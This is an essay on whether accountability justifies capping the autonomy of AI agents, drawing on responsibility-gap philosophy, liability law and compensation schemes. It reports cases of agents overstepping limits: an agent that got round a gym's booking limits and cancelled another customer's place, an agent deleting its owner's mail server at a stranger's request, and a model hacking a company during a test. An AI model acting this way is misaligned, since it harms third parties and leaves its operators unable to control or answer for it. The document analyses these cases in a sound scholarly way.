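# Accountability as a Limit on the Autonomy of AI Agents

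## The argument from accountability and its terms

The argument from accountability is a case for limiting how far AI agents may act on their own. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps, using tools such as a web browser, program code or a payment account. The first premise is that some person or firm must answer for every serious harm an agent causes. The second is that agents can become so autonomous that nobody can answer for the harm they cause. The conclusion is that nobody should build or deploy such agents. The subject draws on moral philosophy, liability law and computer science, and it has become a practical concern as firms give agents access to websites, accounts and other working systems.

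On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported that a man it called Andrew had used an AI agent to book his gym classes. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* gives the details. Andrew ran OpenClaw, an agent program by the developer Peter Steinberger, reportedly with Claude, a model from the US firm Anthropic. The agent found a way round the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the booking software let one user cancel another's place. It tried this on the customer at the head of the list, and the cancellation went through, moving Andrew from fourth place to third. He asked the agent to put the other customer back, but it could not.

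The story should be treated with some caution because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and many readers doubted him. Steinberger said that other agent software could have done the same, but that the newest models from the leading laboratories usually refuse such behaviour. Accounts differ on what the customer lost. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that it was a place in the sold-out class, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), report that it was a place on the waiting list.

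If the story is true, the customer who was first in the queue lost their place, and somebody should presumably answer for that. Andrew is the operator, the person who set the agent running for his own purposes, but he never explicitly approved the cancellation. Steinberger and Anthropic are the developers, who made the agent software and the model respectively, but neither set the task. The company behind the booking software left out a basic check, but it did not cancel anyone's place. Andrew Kay of the security firm Illumio told Information Age that the user's goal was the trigger, the AI's autonomy the accelerant and the broken authorisation the vulnerability. Axios, writing about agents in general, adds that cloud providers and firms that customise agents might share responsibility. The customer could therefore hold any of several parties responsible, but each has a plausible excuse.

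### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Most current agents consist of a large language model and software that gives it a goal and a set of tools. The model produces a next step, the software carries it out and feeds the result back, and this repeats until the task ends. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes agentic systems as pursuing complex, open-ended goals over long periods with minimal human intervention. People call such a system autonomous for at least three reasons, and each affects accountability differently.

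An agent is unsupervised when no human reviews its individual actions before they take effect. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives the example of an agent that can use only a calculator and runs continuously in the background of an application, doing large numbers of sums without supervision. Its user can predict what it will do. The essay treats autonomy as a choice developers make separately from how capable the agent is, since they can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. This matters for accountability because a customer or a court can at least ask the person who left out the approval step why they did so.

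An agent is unpredictable if its makers and users could not have foreseen its particular actions. Andrew's agent was unpredictable, at least to him. He wanted a better place in the queue, and the agent got it by cancelling a stranger's place. Axios found the same pattern across dozens of breaches, in which people defined the objective and agents improvised the means. An unpredictable agent can still have a supervisor. If the software had made the agent show Andrew the cancellation before sending it, the idea would have surprised him just as much, but he could have said no. The kind of behaviour was also less surprising than the act itself, since ASD had already warned that agents may find loopholes that technically achieve an objective but conflict with what the user intended.

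An ownerless agent is one that no identifiable person or firm runs or pays for, so an injured party has nobody to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that nothing technical prevents someone from setting up an AI to trade shares without human confirmation, using bank accounts the AI itself controls. If such a program had no identifiable owner and kept working normally, it might run for a long time, and a government would have no obvious place to intervene. The program might follow a simple trading rule that anyone could predict. Andrew's agent, by contrast, had an owner throughout, who knew within minutes or hours what it had done and told a journalist.

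### What it means to answer for a harm

The usual definition of accountability comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wanted to establish whether European officials and agencies were accountable to anyone, but found the word too vague because people used it for almost any kind of good governance. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a superior, a parliament or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

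This definition excludes openness alone, because publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it. It also excludes consulting people beforehand, since accounting for conduct comes after the fact. Scholars have disagreed about whether sanctions belong in the definition. Bovens includes the possibility of sanctions, though the forum need never impose them and they may be as informal as bad publicity. Sometimes one body judges and another imposes the consequences, as when an ombudsman exposes mismanagement and parliament puts pressure on the minister. By this definition, Andrew's interview was at most a weak form of accountability. He told the story under a first name, apparently voluntarily, and the interview gave the customer no way to question him or get anything from him.

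The agent cannot take the actor's place. It did produce an explanation of sorts, a technical account of why it could not restore the customer to the list. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) explains what the agent lacks by comparing it with a human scientist doing work delegated by an institution. The scientist knows that their actions can affect their own future, and this steadies their conduct before anything goes wrong. When an AI system makes the same mistake, people respond, but the consequences do not reach the process that selected the action. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same three-part scheme to AI and holds that without the last part, a sanction, there is no accountability. Kun's solution is a responsible party whom a forum can question about the AI. The law reaches a similar position. AI agents have no legal personality,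 so their actions must ultimately be attributable to a person, as the Australian law firm Clayton Utz puts it in a note titled *The Secret Agent*.

A demand that someone "answer" for the lost place can still mean several things, and the customer would get something different from each.

The booking system's records might show which account sent the cancellation, and the account might lead to Andrew. Traceability would identify him, but it would not yet establish what he owed.

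With answerability, the customer would get an explanation from someone who can be found and is obliged to give one. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses the word for the first step of the accountability relationship, in which the actor gives reasons, before the forum debates them. Andrew could explain to the customer why the place vanished and why he had given an agent so much freedom, and the customer could still receive nothing else.

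Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or otherwise make it good. Making it good could mean restoring the place, if the gym was able to do what the agent could not, or paying what the place was worth. Liability does not always require bad behavior, since a legal rule could make the operator pay however careful he had been.

Blame would give the customer somebody to resent with good reason, and perhaps a sincere apology, but it requires a person at fault. Andrew asked the agent to move him up a queue, which meant moving him past someone else. He did not ask it to throw anybody out, however, so his fault may be smaller than the wrong the customer suffered. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where blame seems fitting although nobody meets the conditions for it.

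Even a perfect record of who ran which AI agent would not ensure that holding those people accountable is fair or effective. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with ways of tying agents to the humans behind them, concedes that holding the human accountable deters nothing if preventing the harm would have been impracticable. Making that person pay may then seem "unfair, performative, and ineffective".

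### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every serious harm that an AI agent causes must have a human or a firm that answers for it.
2. Above some degree of autonomy, agents cause some serious harms for which no human or firm can answer.
3. Nothing but less autonomy can repair this.
4. Therefore nobody should build or deploy agents above that degree of autonomy.

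The steps are reconstructed from several writers and rest on different kinds of support. The first is a moral claim, though it is also something like a working rule in large organisations. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) want a trace of responsibility so that each problem has a clear owner, and they fear agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no human to switch them off. Andrew's case illustrates the first step but doesn't quite fall under it, because interfering with a gym's waiting list hardly does serious harm. Interfering with a waiting list for surgery would fall under it.

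There is more evidence for the second step. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) takes from the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor the principle that a responsible party needs knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. It adds that AI autonomy weakens both the human's control and the regulator's ability to find out who is responsible. Andrew could have stopped his agent, but he learned of the cancellation only after it had gone through. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a more damaging case, in which an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. The paper adds that when agents trigger one another, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers until it is hard to attribute clearly. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) makes the strongest claim, proving within a formal model of groups of humans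 and agents that a standard assumption behind accountability fails once autonomy passes a computable threshold.

The phrase "degree of autonomy" is misleading, however, because an agent can be autonomous in several ways, which affect accountability differently. An operator who stops supervising an agent is still as easy to find and as able to pay. Unpredictability weakens blame and claims in negligence (liability for failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm), but it does not stop anyone from tracing the agent. The injured person lacks even a name to start from only when the agent has no owner. Surprising behaviour is therefore weak evidence that nobody can pay, and cases of abandoned agents do little to show that Andrew should have reviewed every booking.

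The third step makes the argument a case for a ceiling, a degree of autonomy that no agent in use may exceed, whatever its safeguards. If compulsory insurance, a register of operators or some new legal device could supply an accountable party, the first two steps would support only a conditional limit, which allows any degree of autonomy as long as the operator meets stated conditions. Much of the practical advice sets conditions of this kind rather than banning a class of agents. *Agents of Chaos* calls restricting autonomy critical for unguarded deployments, but also names foundations that today's agents lack, such as verifiable identity and reliable authentication, which designers could build in. One practitioner in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* insisted on human validation for an agent that changes settings on machinery. ASD advises having a human review and approve an agent's actions,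 particularly where the agent may deal with other users or outside services.

The argument also has a small gap before its conclusion. An agent harms nobody until someone runs it, so the first three steps apply more directly to deploying agents than to building them. Testing narrows the gap, because an agent can do harm during testing. In August 2026, as Information Age reported, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, after a misconfiguration gave the model internet access.

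### The call for a cap and the reasons behind it

The argument's conclusion has well-known supporters, but not all of them reach it through accountability. Later writers on the subject often cite the case made by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. The four researchers, all at the AI company Hugging Face, rank systems by how much of a program's course the model determines.

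| Level | What the model does | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Has no effect on the course of the program | Human |
| Router | Chooses between paths that developers laid down | Human over how functions work, system over when they run |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and the inputs to it | Human over which functions run, system over how |
| Multi-step agent | Decides which step comes next and whether to continue | Human over which functions exist, system over the rest |
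| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | System |

Mitchell and colleagues drew a list of fourteen values from statements about agents in industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and considered how each is affected as agents become more autonomous. The results are mixed for some values. For instance, more autonomous agents can be more helpful and efficient, but their errors also take longer to sort out. For privacy, safety and security, the risk rises with autonomy. Security gives the clearest reason for drawing the line at the top level. On the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create breaches its developers never foresaw.

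The paper's historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and only human cross-checking exposed the error. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control. They base this judgement on examples and general reasoning, and do not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. The paper therefore better supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy than any exact limit on autonomy. The title of *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) states the same position against full autonomy.

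Accountability plays almost no part in Mitchell and colleagues' argument. The October 2025 revision of their paper mentions it in only one sentence of the discussion, about autonomous weapons, and does not include it among the fourteen values. Kun attributes to them the claim that people cannot trust AI to be truthful without accountability, but the revision does not contain that claim. Kun also says that a ban on fully autonomous agents would eliminate the need for AI accountability, but this could be true only of the banned agents. The ban would not cover a multi-step agent with a ready-made tool for cancelling bookings, which is one level below full autonomy, yet such an agent could have removed the same customer from the same list.

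The argument from ceded control and the argument from accountability can lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent. A large firm might register and insure an agent that writes its own code, and accept liability in advance for whatever it does. Mitchell and colleagues would still object, because the firm has given up control, but a person the agent injured would know whom to hold responsible. Conversely, someone might set a simple tool-calling program running under a false name and forget about it. That program is in the middle of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, but its victims would find nobody to hold responsible.

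The two cases also depend on different evidence. If agents came to make fewer harmful mistakes than the people they replace, the objection from risk would be much weaker, but somebody would still have to answer for the remaining mistakes. A dependable register of insured operators would meet much of the demand for accountability, but the operators on it could still have given up all control over what their agents do.

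## Whether every harm needs someone to answer for it

The first premise, that someone must answer for every serious harm an agent causes, has three readings. The weakest requires someone to compensate the victim. The next requires someone to explain what happened and justify their own part in it. The strongest requires someone to be to blame. Anyone with money, including an insurer, can pay compensation, and anyone who chose to use the agent can explain that choice, but neither paying nor explaining makes a person blameworthy. The blame reading would therefore give the strongest support for a limit on autonomy, but it is also the hardest to defend.

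### Four gaps and what they support

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the phrase "responsibility gap" covers four separate problems. The last column of the table matches each problem with the reading of the premise it best supports.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | A crash involving an automated driving system that no individual could predict or prevent | Blame, and to some extent compensation |
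| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons and actions to others | A doctor who cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to her patient | Explanation |
| Public accountability | A public body that explains its actions to a public forum | A government that relies on private firms' AI systems for its decisions | Explanation, with a forum that can demand it |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits | None directly, since the duty comes before the harm |

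Arguments that every harm needs someone to answer for it usually appeal to deterrence, the victim's claim to an explanation, public trust, and the citizen's claim to reasons from a public authority. These grounds don't all support the same reading of the premise.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can legitimately escape blame will put less effort into safety. An experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* examined whether people can deflect punishment by delegating to an artificial agent, but it measured only punishment and could not tell whether participants punished for moral reasons. Having to pay compensation also deters carelessness, because a firm that pays for every injury its agents cause has a reason to prevent injuries, whether or not anyone blames it. Deterrence therefore supports compensation at least as well as it supports blame, provided the money comes from someone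 who can reduce the risk. If compensation comes from a general fund to which every operator contributes the same amount, no operator saves money by being careful.

The victim's claim to an explanation is separate from any wish to punish. People constantly ask one another why they did things, often just to understand, and expecting to be asked makes them more careful. The doctor in the table cannot tell her patient how the system distinguished a positive diagnosis from a negative one, but she can say why she relied on it, how often it is right and what else she checked. An operator can give the same kind of account of an agent, however unpredictable the agent is. Opacity therefore removes only part of the explanation, though what remains may not satisfy a patient who wants to know how the machine reached its answer.

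Citizens have a stronger claim against public authorities, and it does not depend on injury. Someone refused a welfare benefit may demand reasons even if the refusal was correct. In older agencies the citizen could ask a case worker who had some discretion. With digital systems, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, much of that discretion has passed to programmers and data analysts, who may be employed by private contractors and whose work the public rarely sees. They cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who found contractors unable or unwilling to disclose why their systems for allocating welfare in some US states had failed. Paying the missing benefits does not by itself meet the citizen's claim, because the person still does not know whether the office treated them lawfully.

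The gap in active responsibility arises before any harm occurs. People may fail to recognise a duty, like a manager who sincerely believes that protecting users' privacy is someone else's job. They may also recognise a duty but fail to meet it, like soldiers who know the law of war but lack the training, or the strength to resist pressure, needed to use a new weapon lawfully. Paying victims afterwards doesn't fill this gap, because a fund could compensate everyone even if nobody tried to reduce injuries. Conversely, a firm could fulfil its duty and still cause an injury that was nobody's fault.

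### Harms without a culprit

People already live with many harms that have no culprit. When lightning kills a farmer, nobody has to answer to the family for it, and the state or an insurer may help them without having caused the loss. The case is harder when a careful surgeon damages a nerve that lies in an unusual position. The patient can reasonably expect the surgeon to explain what happened, but has no good reason to blame the surgeon. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) gives the similar example of a driver whose wheel comes off although she drives responsibly and has the car checked regularly. She is blameless because she had no control over the accident.

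Whether the surgeon's patient receives compensation depends on the country. Since 1974, New Zealand's accident compensation scheme has used levies and taxes to pay for treatment and part of lost earnings after accidental injuries, whoever caused them. In return, people with covered injuries generally cannot sue for compensatory damages. A patient who wants an explanation can complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, a separate office that can investigate. In the United States, Congress created a programme in 1986 that uses a tax on each dose of certain vaccines to compensate people injured by them. Claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer or the doctor did anything wrong.

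These schemes are strong evidence against the blame reading. Both countries allow useful activities that injure some people even when nobody is at fault, and they look after the injured without having to find someone to blame. The schemes are weaker evidence that society can do without scrutiny, because regulators examine vaccines before anyone receives them and New Zealand investigates medical complaints separately.

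Under the traditional common-law rule, the owner of a dog that bit a visitor was strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they had been, only if they had reason to think the dog dangerous. Many US states have since passed laws that make owners pay even for a first bite. Under either rule, the visitor can question the owner, even if the owner owes no compensation. A four-year-old who knocks over an elderly neighbour is too young to blame, but the neighbour will turn to the parents, who can at least explain how they were supervising the child.

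Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, build a theory on cases like the child's. A society does not give small children the right to act freely, because they cannot recognise other people's rights or answer for violating them. Autonomous machines cannot do these things either, so on this view a machine may act only under a right that its user lends it. The user takes on responsibility before the machine acts, and a responsibility gap seems to arise only if people forget that the machine had no right of its own to act freely.

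An AI agent is more like a dog than like lightning, because someone chooses to acquire it for their own purposes, knowing that it may do something unexpected. It also differs from a child, because parents do not usually have children in order to use them, and a child will grow up to answer for itself. An operator who releases an agent chooses to expose other people to a risk for the operator's own benefit, which is a good reason to ask the operator for compensation and an explanation when the agent causes harm.

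That choice does not by itself make the operator blameworthy. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke point out that a traveller who knows she might be mugged on holiday is not responsible if it happens. The comparison is imperfect because she risks only her own safety, but it still raises a problem for their theory, which is meant to settle who deserves blame or punishment. A user who lends an agent a right may be the proper person to pay and explain, but has done nothing wrong if they took every reasonable precaution.

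### The demand for someone to punish

Victims and onlookers often want more than payment. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher predicts a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves it. He argues that people readily see events as somebody's doing, and that they will punish those who break a group's norms even at a cost to themselves. In experiments, they tend to match the punishment to what the offender deserves, even when they say they favour deterrence. He also argues that as robots take on more work, they will cause more harm in total, even if each robot is safer than a human. In his view, the robots lack the mental capacities that would make them deserve punishment. Their makers neither intended nor recklessly risked behaviour that the robots learned for themselves, and in a large team each person's share of any blame is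 small.

Danaher doesn't use this as an objection to autonomous robots. Gaps in compensation are fairly easy to fill, for example with strict liability or social insurance funds, but finding a culprit is harder. Senior managers could answer for robots as commanders answer for troops, but that might punish people who do not deserve it. Danaher's example is Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for his soldiers' war crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know what they were doing. Holding managers responsible in this way might also delay useful machines, and it would be hard to apply to scattered developers with no clear hierarchy.

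If people want punishment and there is no proper target, they may turn on an improper one, or lose trust in the law and carry out the punishment themselves. There is a little evidence of this, though it falls far short of showing a general loss of faith in the courts. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, notes that after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

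Kneer and Christen surveyed 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a story in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was human and others that it was an AI system. The two groups gave similar ratings of how wrong the bombing was on a scale from 1 to 7, with no statistically significant difference. People therefore did not appear to treat the act as a mere accident when a machine had done it. But people can judge an act wrong without wanting to punish anybody, and a war crime is very different from an error in an office. Kneer and Christen also cite other studies in which people readily blamed robots. Blaming a robot might satisfy the desire for a culprit, but it could also let careless humans escape blame.

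Kraaijeveld questions whether the desire to punish should be satisfied at all. Drawing on Isaac Wiegman, he argues that anger at wrongdoers evolved because punishing them had useful effects. People would therefore feel that offenders deserve to suffer whether or not it was true, so the feeling is poor evidence that it is. He concludes that when a robot has done harm and nobody is to blame, people should restrain the urge to punish, much as they should restrain an unwanted bias. Even someone who believes in retribution has little reason to object, because, as Danaher concedes, no deserving person has escaped punishment in such a case. The retribution gap gives governments a reason to explain these cases carefully to the public, but only a weak reason to demand a culprit for each one.

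### Whether a gap is a problem at all

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more sceptical still. He counts a case as a responsibility gap only if the system's autonomy frees everyone from blame. He imagines an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks. It injures bystanders in a way she could not have predicted. She is still to blame because she was careless. Autonomy does not excuse carelessness or malice, so a gap can arise only where everybody took due care. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but not with an autonomous one.

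This partly answers the worry about deterrence. Others can still justly blame careless people, punish them and make them pay, and these are the people society most needs to deter. Königs also considers the philosopher Robert Sparrow's worry about weapons, that killing people without anyone being responsible shows contempt for them. He replies that sending a message of respect matters much less than saving even one life. A government could show respect in other ways, such as by building monuments, and the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them.

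One reply is that a responsibility gap is bad by definition. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, compares it to a calamity, since a hurricane at sea that troubles nobody is not a calamity. Champagne argues that if it is good to be able to assign responsibility, it must be bad to be unable to. This is partly a dispute about words. Königs accepts that other philosophers build the problem into the definition, and says that on their definition he would deny that responsibility gaps exist. Under either definition, philosophers still need to show that a harm is worse because nobody deserves blame for it.

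Champagne's more substantial objection is that nobody can "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous robot does, so it makes no sense to ask engineers to try. But a developer can limit an agent without foreseeing its particular actions, for example by withholding the tool that cancels other people's bookings. Champagne also allows that the people who release robots could accept real consequences in advance, which sounds more like a conditional limit on autonomy than an absolute one.

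Königs's argument is also vulnerable because it depends on a clear line between careful and careless conduct. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller likewise compare AI with bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but reply that the comparison comes close to assuming what it needs to prove. Bridge engineers have established standards of care, but it is still unclear whether anyone can set similar standards for AI. Until someone does, many operators will be able to say that they took due care, and a court will find it hard to contradict them. Because Königs writes about blame, he also leaves open whether a blameless public authority must still give citizens its reasons.

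Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome when a choice is tragic, meaning that every option violates a genuine duty. A doctor who can save only one of two patients will feel that she has failed the other, however good her reasons. People sometimes pretend that such choices are not tragic, and sometimes accept the burden themselves or pass it to someone else, who then suffers instead. Social media companies, for example, pass it to the moderators who review disturbing posts. A machine does not suffer, so delegating the choice to one could spare everybody, unless people then blame whoever delegated it.

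The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that a hospital's managers remain responsible for how it distributes money even if they let a machine decide. Danaher replies that delegating a choice may be blameless even when making it could not be, just as two farmers in a dispute may be right to appoint an arbitrator whatever the arbitrator decides. He adds that it may be unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice at all. Another objection is that firms will use machines to escape blame. Danaher cites a charge that Facebook used the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for anti-Semitic advertising. He answers that institutions should openly discuss whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it, and that social insurance funds could pay for unexpected harm.

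Most of what agents do falls outside this argument because it doesn't involve tragic choices. Moving a customer down a gym's waiting list is not a tragic choice, and neither is deleting a mail server. Even where the argument applies, Danaher gives up blame but keeps compensation. The argument is weakest on explanation. Danaher suggests that a system for tragic choices might sometimes be better if it hid how it weighed one value against another, but citizens have a particularly strong claim to know this in many of the examples, such as dividing a health budget.

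### 100 injuries against 20

Suppose that people doing a certain job injure 100 others a year, always through somebody's wrongdoing, and that AI agents doing the same job would injure 20, with no wrongdoer in any case. Driverless cars have made this kind of trade-off familiar. Let *h* be how bad an injury is when somebody answers for it, and *g* how much worse it is when nobody does. The people cause a total harm of 100*h* and the agents 20(*h* + *g*). The agents are worse only if *g* is greater than 4*h*, so to prefer the people, one must think that an injury is more than five times as bad when nobody answers for it.

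On the compensation reading, the premise gives no reason to keep the people. Someone must pay the agents' 20 victims, but at the same amount per injury, this would cost a fifth as much as compensating the people's 100 victims. Even if nobody paid the 20, the agents would usually be better. Victims as a group would be better off with the people only if compensation made up for more than 80 per cent of each loss, so that the harm left over from 100 injuries was less than the harm from 20. Money rarely does that for a serious injury, and whoever paid the compensation would bear the losses that the victims recovered.

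If answering for a harm means explaining it, someone must tell the 20 victims why the agents were used and what precautions were taken. An operator can usually do this, so people seldom have to choose between explanation and safety. If they did, explanation would have to be worth a great deal to justify choosing it over safety. Most people would rather break a leg once and never learn why than break it five times and get a full explanation each time.

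Only the blame reading counts against the agents, since none of the 20 injuries has a culprit. But each of the 100 injuries also involves a wrong, and it is hard to see why that should make the situation better. There is a good case for blaming someone who does wrong, but that is no reason to want the wrong done. Having someone to blame therefore cannot by itself outweigh the 80 extra injuries. Blame could matter indirectly, if operators who faced none became careless and the 20 injuries grew towards 100, but making operators pay for injuries would also discourage carelessness.

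Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that a good record gives no one a "moral discount". An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average is still responsible for a wrong they commit. This is true, so the operator of a safe agent cannot dismiss an injury by pointing to the average, but it does not follow that the other 80 people should have been injured.

Fairness is a more serious concern. If the same 100,000 people face the risk in both cases, each person's chance of injury falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, and everyone benefits. Simpson and Müller require a new technology to reduce the risk to each person as well as the total. That condition fails if the 100 people injured before were mostly workers who had accepted the risk, and the 20 injured now are passers-by who used to be safe. The passers-by would have a real complaint, but they would have it even if someone were to blame for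 each of the 20 injuries.

The answer may be different for official decisions, because an explained mistake is easier to correct. For example, human officials might wrongly refuse 100 people a benefit each year and give reasons, while an agent wrongly refuses 20 and gives none, so nobody can appeal effectively. If appeals reverse more than 80 of the officials' mistakes, fewer people wrongly end up without the benefit under the officials than under the agent. Giving reasons could then matter more than the agent's lower error rate, at least where waiting for an appeal does little damage.

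## Whether autonomy leaves no one at fault

Someone can usually pay for a harm or explain it, so the second premise is easiest to defend as a claim about blame, namely that some harms are nobody's fault because an agent was so autonomous. Philosophers argued for this claim long before anyone had an agent like Andrew's, using lifts, robot pets and weapons as examples.

### Control and foresight

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, in which he argues that people hold whoever controls a machine responsible for what it does. A manufacturer's manual specifies how a machine behaves, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and is responsible for them. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles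 to explode.

Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, in response to surroundings its makers never saw.
3. Its manufacturer and operator therefore cannot predict or control its particular actions.
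4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for the harm those actions cause.

One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but cannot promise that the lift will fetch any particular passenger promptly. Better engineering would not remove such errors, because the system learns by making them.

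Matthias describes the loss of control as gradual. A programmer of ordinary software can read and correct every instruction, but someone who trains a neural network can only test its behaviour from outside. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the code instead of the designer. A software agent also acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may learn of a fault only much later. Current agents can surprise people without learning anything on the job, as Andrew's did. The argument still applies to them, because it relies only on the lack of prediction and control in step 3.

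The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. A man who fires a rifle into the air in a crowded town cannot predict where the bullet will land, but he is plainly at fault if it hits someone, because he knows enough about the risk to know that he should not fire. Matthias considers statistical knowledge only briefly. He writes that even if 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly, that does not guarantee that a given lift will make no errors, so it does not help to settle who is responsible. But people often blame one another for taking risks they understood only statistically. Matthias also concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, though he sets this aside as a different point. It is central to the second premise, because a person who failed to give a warning has something to answer for.

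Matthias wants morality and the law to find a way to deal with the gap. He does not conclude that people should stop using learning machines, which he thinks is unrealistic.

### Programmer, commander and machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues for a prohibition, but only of autonomous weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. In his view, a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He considers each candidate for responsibility for the bombing and rejects them all.

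Programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepts the risk by using it. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

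The commander is harder to rule out. Sparrow concedes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense of being unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, where shells may miss but the officer who decided to fire remains responsible. He rules out the commander only when the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence its actions but do not determine them.

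The remaining candidate is the machine. Sparrow argues that it could be responsible only if it could be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could destroy the machine, but it is hard to imagine the machine suffering in a way that would satisfy a grieving relative. If it could suffer like that, sending it to war would be as serious as sending a human soldier.

Sparrow's concession about artillery greatly weakens his argument as support for a limit on AI agents. He agrees that unpredictability alone does not relieve the person who deploys a weapon of responsibility, and unpredictability is mostly what people have observed in agents. His argument applies only to agents whose choices are their own in some stronger sense than being unpredictable, and he assumes from the start that nobody else can be responsible for such choices. He does not explain this stronger sense, writing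 that the weapon's ability to choose otherwise "must remain somewhat mysterious". A regulator could hardly base a limit on a property that nobody knows how to detect.

The assumption is also doubtful in itself. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but are too young to be responsible for them, so no one seems responsible for the deaths they cause. Yet in 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of enlisting children under fifteen and using them in fighting. The prosecutors did not have to prove that he controlled what each child did. The comparison is imperfect, because recruiting children wrongs them, whereas sending a robot to war presumably does not wrong the robot. Sparrow could also reply that still no one is responsible for the individual killings. But a commander can be at fault for using fighters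 whose choices he does not control.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by looking at the whole chain of command. Commanders can be at fault, for example, for giving a weapon badly written rules of engagement or for failing to make sure it is safe to use. This answer works well when someone in the chain was careless, but if everyone did their job properly, no one is at fault.

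### Fault in the earlier choice

A very drunk driver may be physically unable to avoid a pedestrian, but nobody accepts this as an excuse, because the driver was at fault earlier for choosing to drink and then drive. An operator who could not control what an agent did may likewise be at fault for having released it or given it a payment account. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, describe a similar argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that a commander may have no control over a particular harm, but does control the risk of it when deciding whether to use an autonomous weapon.

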